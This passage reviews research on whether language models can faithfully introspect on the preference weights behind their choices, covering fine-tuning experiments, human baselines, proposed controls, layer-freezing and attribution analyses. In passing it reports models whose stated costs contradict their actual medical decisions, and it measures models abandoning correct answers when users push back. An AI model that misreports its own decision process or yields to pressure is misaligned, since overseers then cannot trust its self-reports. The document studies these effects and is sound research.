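For the native weights, the researchers trained on all 100 original agents and tested on the 100 unseen ones. No training example mentioned Valjean or cereal. Faithfulness still rose by 0.25 and 0.30, slightly more than for the instilled weights, but this training used twice as many examples.

### How people do on a similar task

Plunkett and colleagues compare the trained models with people, for whom they give a best figure of about 0.80. That figure comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), in which participants made 100 choices between rental homes or between films, then reported the weight they had put on each of nine attributes.

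| | First study of homes | Second study of homes | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of each person's own correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Relationship across all participants' weights | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.52 |

The best human average is therefore 0.86, not 0.80. The second row is the fairer comparison, because the figures for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also pool the weights of all agents. By that measure, both trained models come close to or match the best human result.

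People had an easier task in some ways, because they reported after choosing and could remember what they had picked. In the studies of homes, about half the participants relied on a single attribute, so they could get a perfect score by naming it. Without these participants, the averages for homes fall to 0.75 and 0.82.

Morris and colleagues also recruited observers, showed each one all of another participant's choices, and paid them for accurately reporting that person's weights. The observers were less accurate than the people who had made the choices. This is evidence that people know something about their decisions that they don't infer from the choices alone. There is no such comparison for the native reports of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

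### Why the native figures are weaker evidence

The native and instilled figures are similar but support different conclusions. Macbeth's weights are random, and the starting models' reports were almost unrelated to the learned ones, so the information in the 0.54 must have come from fine-tuning.

For Valjean, common sense could produce both the choice and the report. A model might choose the cereal with less sugar because most people want less, and report a negative weight on sugar for the same reason, without the report depending on how it chose. If common sense is the only link between the two, then

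$$r(\text{report, native})=r(\text{report, common sense})\times r(\text{common sense, native})$$

Reports and choices can reach a faithfulness of 0.46 just by each correlating with common sense at about 0.68. Reaching 0.71 takes correlations of only 0.84, which is plausible for attributes like price and noise. If reports and choices agree only on the signs of the weights, they can still correlate at about 0.75, which is higher than either model's native score after training.

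Common sense is a weaker explanation for why introspection training helped. The correct answers in the training examples were random weights, so a model that reported common-sense preferences would have got about half the signs wrong, and training should have discouraged this. The models must have learned something about reporting that also applied to agents they had not been trained on.

They could have learned something quite mundane, such as what a negative number means. About half the target weights are negative, so the examples show the convention clearly. A researcher could test this explanation by adding a sentence such as "use a negative number if you prefer less of something" to the prompt and measuring native faithfulness again without introspection training. If it rose from 0.46 to nearly 0.71, the training had helped mostly by clarifying the question.

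A placebo would test for other effects of the format. A copy of the model would train on the same report prompts, but with the weights swapped between agents. It would learn to give a wide range of positive and negative numbers unrelated to its choices. Only an improvement beyond the placebo's would suggest that the model had become better at reporting what drives its choices.

### Controls for a native report

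One control is to test whether another model's reports predict the weights just as well. This requires no new data, because Plunkett and colleagues have choices and reports from both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for the same 100 unseen agents. If GPT-4o-mini's reports predict GPT-4o's native weights as well as GPT-4o's own reports do, then GPT-4o's reports are no evidence that GPT-4o has special knowledge of itself.

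A tie would mean little if the two models had nearly identical weights. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, estimate how much there is for a model to know about itself as

$$1-\left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

where $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of other models, and $c$ is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If GPT-4o's native weights correlated at 0.75 with the average of other models' weights and the ceiling were 0.87, about 26% of the reliable variation would be specific to GPT-4o. Only that part can distinguish self-knowledge from a good general idea of what models choose.

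Blandfort and Pawar tested 12 model configurations, including versions of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on nine behaviours, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back. When models saw the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves correlated with their actual behaviour at 0.24. Their predictions for "capable AI agents in general" did at least as well, at 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves reached 0.35. The models seem to have based their predictions on a general theory of AI assistants rather than on knowledge of themselves.

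Other experiments have found an advantage for self-prediction. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to predict properties of its own answers, such as their second character, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found a smaller advantage without fine-tuning, on tasks such as predicting a later word of an answer.

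But a model can have an advantage in predicting itself simply because it resembles itself more than any other model does. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested for this with 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random seed used in training. Each model was asked which of two sentences was more grammatical, or which word fitted better, and its answers were compared with the probabilities it gave the text itself. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than we would expect from its similarity to the other models. For native weights, GPT-4o-mini is therefore a useful comparison for GPT-4o, but a near-copy of GPT-4o with slightly different preferences would be a better one.

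A second control tests whether the report depends on Valjean. The researcher asks the same model to report the weights of "a person" choosing cereal, does the same for the other products, and checks whether these generic reports predict the native weights equally well. The reports for the named agents may still add something, which a partial correlation measures:

$$r_{\text{added}}=\frac{r_{vn}-r_{pn}\,r_{vp}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{pn}^2)(1-r_{vp}^2)}}$$

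Here $v$ stands for the reports about named agents, $p$ for the placeholder reports and $n$ for the native weights. Suppose the named reports correlate with the native weights at 0.46, the placeholder reports at an invented 0.42, and the two sets of reports with each other at 0.8. The partial correlation is then about 0.23. With 500 weights, this is clearly above zero, but it is only about half the raw correlation of 0.46.

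The report could still be accurate if the partial correlation were zero, because the model might choose for Valjean exactly as it would for anyone and report this correctly. The placeholder tests whether the report contains anything about the agent, and the other model's guesses test for anything about the model.

The third control is to correlate only the sizes of the reported and native weights, because common sense is usually enough to predict the signs. This check is also useful for instilled weights, since a model that reported every sign correctly could still reach the 0.74 and 0.75 in the table even if its reported sizes were unrelated to the true ones.

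### Stated and revealed costs in medical decisions

Yamin and colleagues also asked the models in their medical experiment what costs they would assign to a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. The experiment involved no named agent and no preference fine-tuning. For each patient, the researchers used the model's own estimate of the probability of illness to calculate which decision the stated costs implied and which the fitted costs implied. The table shows how often each matched the model's actual decision.

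| | Costs stated for the task | Costs stated for a specific patient | Costs fitted to the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |

With three possible decisions, picking at random would match a third of the time. The costs stated by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched its decisions less often than that. On the diabetes cases, the stated costs matched none of its decisions, while the fitted costs matched almost 99%. This is probably because the model nearly always deferred the diagnosis but reported costs that made deferring a poor choice.

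The comparison favours the fitted costs, since the researchers chose them to match these same decisions. This could explain much of the gap for Llama 4 Scout, where the gap is small, but not for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning or DeepSeek R1. Showing the model a specific patient, as Plunkett and colleagues do with a pair of vacuums, didn't reliably help.

This looks worse than a correlation of 0.46, partly because the test is stricter. A correlation can be high when the reported weights have the right signs and roughly the right order, but a decision depends on their exact ratios. All four models tended to exaggerate how bad a missed illness is relative to a false alarm. The stricter test would be easy to run on native weights, by using the model's reported weights for Valjean to predict his 100 cereal choices. If the reports predicted fewer choices correctly than a rule that gave all five attributes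 equal weight, they would have no practical use, even if the correlation were high.

### Accurate reports can appear long after accurate choices

Atkinson and colleagues tracked how faithfully models reported their weights throughout preference fine-tuning, without training them to report. Before fine-tuning, all the Qwen3 models except the smallest reported their native weights more accurately than chance, perhaps because common sense shaped both their choices and their reports.

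Preference fine-tuning breaks this link, because it gives the agents random preferences. If the reports continue to follow common sense, they no longer match the choices. In the 32B model that the researchers studied most closely, faithfulness was low after 1,000 updates, even though the model had already learned most of the preferences:

| | 1,000 updates | 3,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of choices with target weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
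| Correlation of reports with choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The second 2,000 updates improved the model's choices only modestly but greatly improved its reports. All the additional examples were choices, so the model learned to report its new preferences without training on any correct reports. This makes GPT-4o's untrained reports in 2025 less surprising. A researcher who had stopped after 1,000 updates would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't report its preferences.

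The result is not universal, and the researchers had chosen this run's settings partly to get accurate reports. When they compared model sizes using a standard set of settings, only the 32B model began to recover the faithfulness it had lost. In the Gemma-4 replication, some runs of the 31B model scored at least 0.8 on faithfulness, while all the other runs with accurate choices scored 0.3 or less. Gemma also showed no delay, because faithfulness either rose along with the choices or stayed low.

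The 4B and 8B Qwen3 models ended with clearly negative faithfulness, so their reports tended to be the reverse of their choices. Leftover common sense can't easily explain this, because random preferences should be unrelated to common sense rather than opposed to it. Atkinson and colleagues consider the cause unknown.

When the researchers let the 32B model reason before choosing and reporting, its faithfulness stayed comparatively high throughout training. Perhaps the model could work out its preferences in writing before it could state them directly. This was a single run, but it suggests that a model that scores low when it must answer immediately may still report accurately when it can reason first.

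### Where the network stores the preference

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. If fine-tuning stores Macbeth's preferences near the end of the stack, they may affect the choice between A and B but be unavailable to the earlier layers that turn information into a verbal report.

Atkinson and colleagues first tested this by removing the fine-tuned corrections from one layer after another and noting when the choices and reports stopped following the targets. In the 3,000-update model, this happened five or six layers earlier in the 64-layer network than in the 1,000-update model. The preferences had apparently moved to earlier layers as the reports became accurate.

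That is only a correlation between two changes, so the researchers also controlled where a model could store its preferences. They used Qwen3-14B, which reports poorly when fine-tuning can change all 40 of its layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers and froze the rest, the reports became much more faithful. The improvement might have come from adjusting fewer parameters, so they also tried freezing the early layers and training only the later ones. Faithfulness was then around zero or negative, however many layers they trained.

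The freezing experiment is good evidence that a preference's location affects how accurately the model reports it, since the researchers set the location. It fits the idea that accurate reports require the preference to be stored where the model's existing language abilities can use it. But it doesn't show that reports and choices use the same stored preference. Early layers could hold one record for choosing and another for reporting.

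### Do choices and reports use the same parts of the network?

Atkinson and colleagues use "grounding" to mean that a report is caused by the process it describes. To look for it, they trained small adapters, each for a single new character, on top of either the 1,000-update or the 3,000-update model. They kept 32 pairs in which both adapters had learned the same character's preferences well, but the one on the 1,000-update model reported them poorly (faithfulness below 0.3) and the one on the 3,000-update model reported them accurately (above 0.9).

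They then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to a choice and to a report. The method, attribution patching, turns the adapter up from off to on in seven steps and uses gradients to measure how each part affects the answer along the way. In simplified form, the score of part $s$ is

$$a_s=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{k=1}^{7}\delta_s^{(k)}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta_s}$$

where $\delta_s^{(k)}$ is what the part adds to the network's activity at step $k$, and $L$ is how far the model's predictions are from those with the adapter fully on. The gradient is evaluated at each step, and the full calculation also sums over the tokens in the prompt. This produces one long list of scores for choices and another for reports. The cosine of the two lists is the attribution similarity, which is near 1 if both tasks rely on the same parts in the same proportions.

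The average similarity was 0.34 for the adapters with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others, a difference of 0.26 with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.36. Layer 38 contributed most to reports in both groups. It also contributed most to choices in the accurate group, but layer 49 did in the inaccurate group, which again suggests that the preference was stored in a layer too late to affect the reports.

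Attribution scores are approximations, so the researchers checked them by intervention. They ranked an adapter's matrices by importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and tested the model on the other task. Adapters with accurate reports recovered a given share of the full adapter's effect with 8 to 12 times fewer matrices. Many of the same parts produced both their choices and their reports.

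A similarity score can't reliably show whether an individual model is an accurate reporter. The scores varied more among the accurate reporters, with a standard deviation of 0.26, than in the other group, where it was 0.10. If both distributions were roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen accurate reporter would score higher than a randomly chosen model from the other group about 82% of the time. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are right but don't come from the process they describe.

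Comparing the accurate and inaccurate adapters is also difficult because every accurate one uses the 3,000-update model and every inaccurate one uses the 1,000-update model. The extra training might have raised the similarity for reasons unrelated to reporting. Comparing characters within one model avoids this problem. Across 100 characters in the 1,000-update model, those with higher similarity tended to have more faithful reports, but the correlation was only 0.20, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.38. The researchers describe this as a sign of life rather than a finding in its own right.

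### The objection that training stores a self-description

Even when the weights are random and the reports accurate, a model may not be reporting on how it chooses. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices could make the model choose noisy condos and, separately, make the statement "Macbeth dislikes quiet" more probable. The report would then be correct because the same examples produced both effects, and it would stay the same if someone later changed only the choices. Researchers call this causal bypassing, because training changes the report without involving the process that the report describes.

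Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge the possibility. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) develops it into a stricter standard with two conditions. The first is privileged access, meaning the report must depend on something inside the model that can't be inferred from the prompt. The second is that the report must come from a representation of the model's own processing. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passes a threshold would fail the second condition. Its internal state would cause the message, which would often be right, but the program wouldn't represent that state as its own.

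Singh and colleagues call the 2025 experiment the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, and think it handles the first condition well. They say the model's access to its weights is privileged only in a limited sense, because an outsider who can collect the model's choices can estimate the same weights by regression. They think it is still unclear whether the experiment meets the second condition, because the model could be retrieving a stored fact about Macbeth's preferences rather than monitoring a decision.

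Binder and colleagues tested whether a model's reports follow a change in its behaviour. They took a model they had trained to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it again to change that behaviour, without giving it any facts about the change. Its predictions shifted towards the new behaviour. But the objection still applies, because the second fine-tuning could also have changed the behaviour and the self-description separately.

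The internal evidence from Qwen3 is a better answer. If choices and reports came from separate records, the parts of an adapter that matter for choices should help little in reproducing reports. They helped a great deal in the accurate group and much less in the inaccurate group. For instilled weights, this makes a complete bypass unlikely in many of these models, though an average similarity of 0.34 is consistent with a partial one.

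It doesn't meet the second condition of Singh and colleagues. A single stored fact, such as Macbeth's dislike of quiet, could influence both the choice and the report and produce high attribution similarity without the model observing itself choose. That may be good enough for someone who only wants to know which condo the model will pick. If the same fact drives both, changing it should change the report as well as the choice, whereas a separate self-description could go out of date without anyone noticing.

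A more direct test would be to intervene after training. The researcher would find the internal activity that makes the model choose noisy condos for Macbeth, reverse it, and ask the model to report Macbeth's weights. If the reported weight on quiet changed from −81 to a large positive number, a self-description stored separately during training couldn't easily explain the change. The researcher would also need to check that the intervention didn't change Macbeth's other four weights, since a broad disturbance could alter the choice and the report independently.

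### What a test of native weights would require

Atkinson and colleagues did not apply their internal test to native weights, and it can't be used on them without changes. An adapter contains only what fine-tuning added, so the researchers knew where to look for a new character's preferences. Valjean's weight on sugar has no adapter and depends on the model's original parameters, which also store what the model learned about English, the novel and everything else.

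Intervening on the model's activity would avoid this problem. A researcher could look for a pattern of activity that makes sugar count more heavily against a cereal, strengthen it by different amounts, and measure both the model's choices and its reports. If the choices and reports changed together, they would probably share a cause. The experiment should include attributes on which the model's default differs from what people usually like, because a report based only on common sense would be wrong about them.

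A positive result wouldn't refute the common-sense explanation. The model may assume that people in general want less sugar, and use that assumption both to choose Valjean's cereal and to report his weights. The report would then be grounded, because the assumption it describes drives the choice, but it would contain nothing specific to Valjean. To check whether the report is specific to him, the researcher would still have to compare it with the report for "a person".
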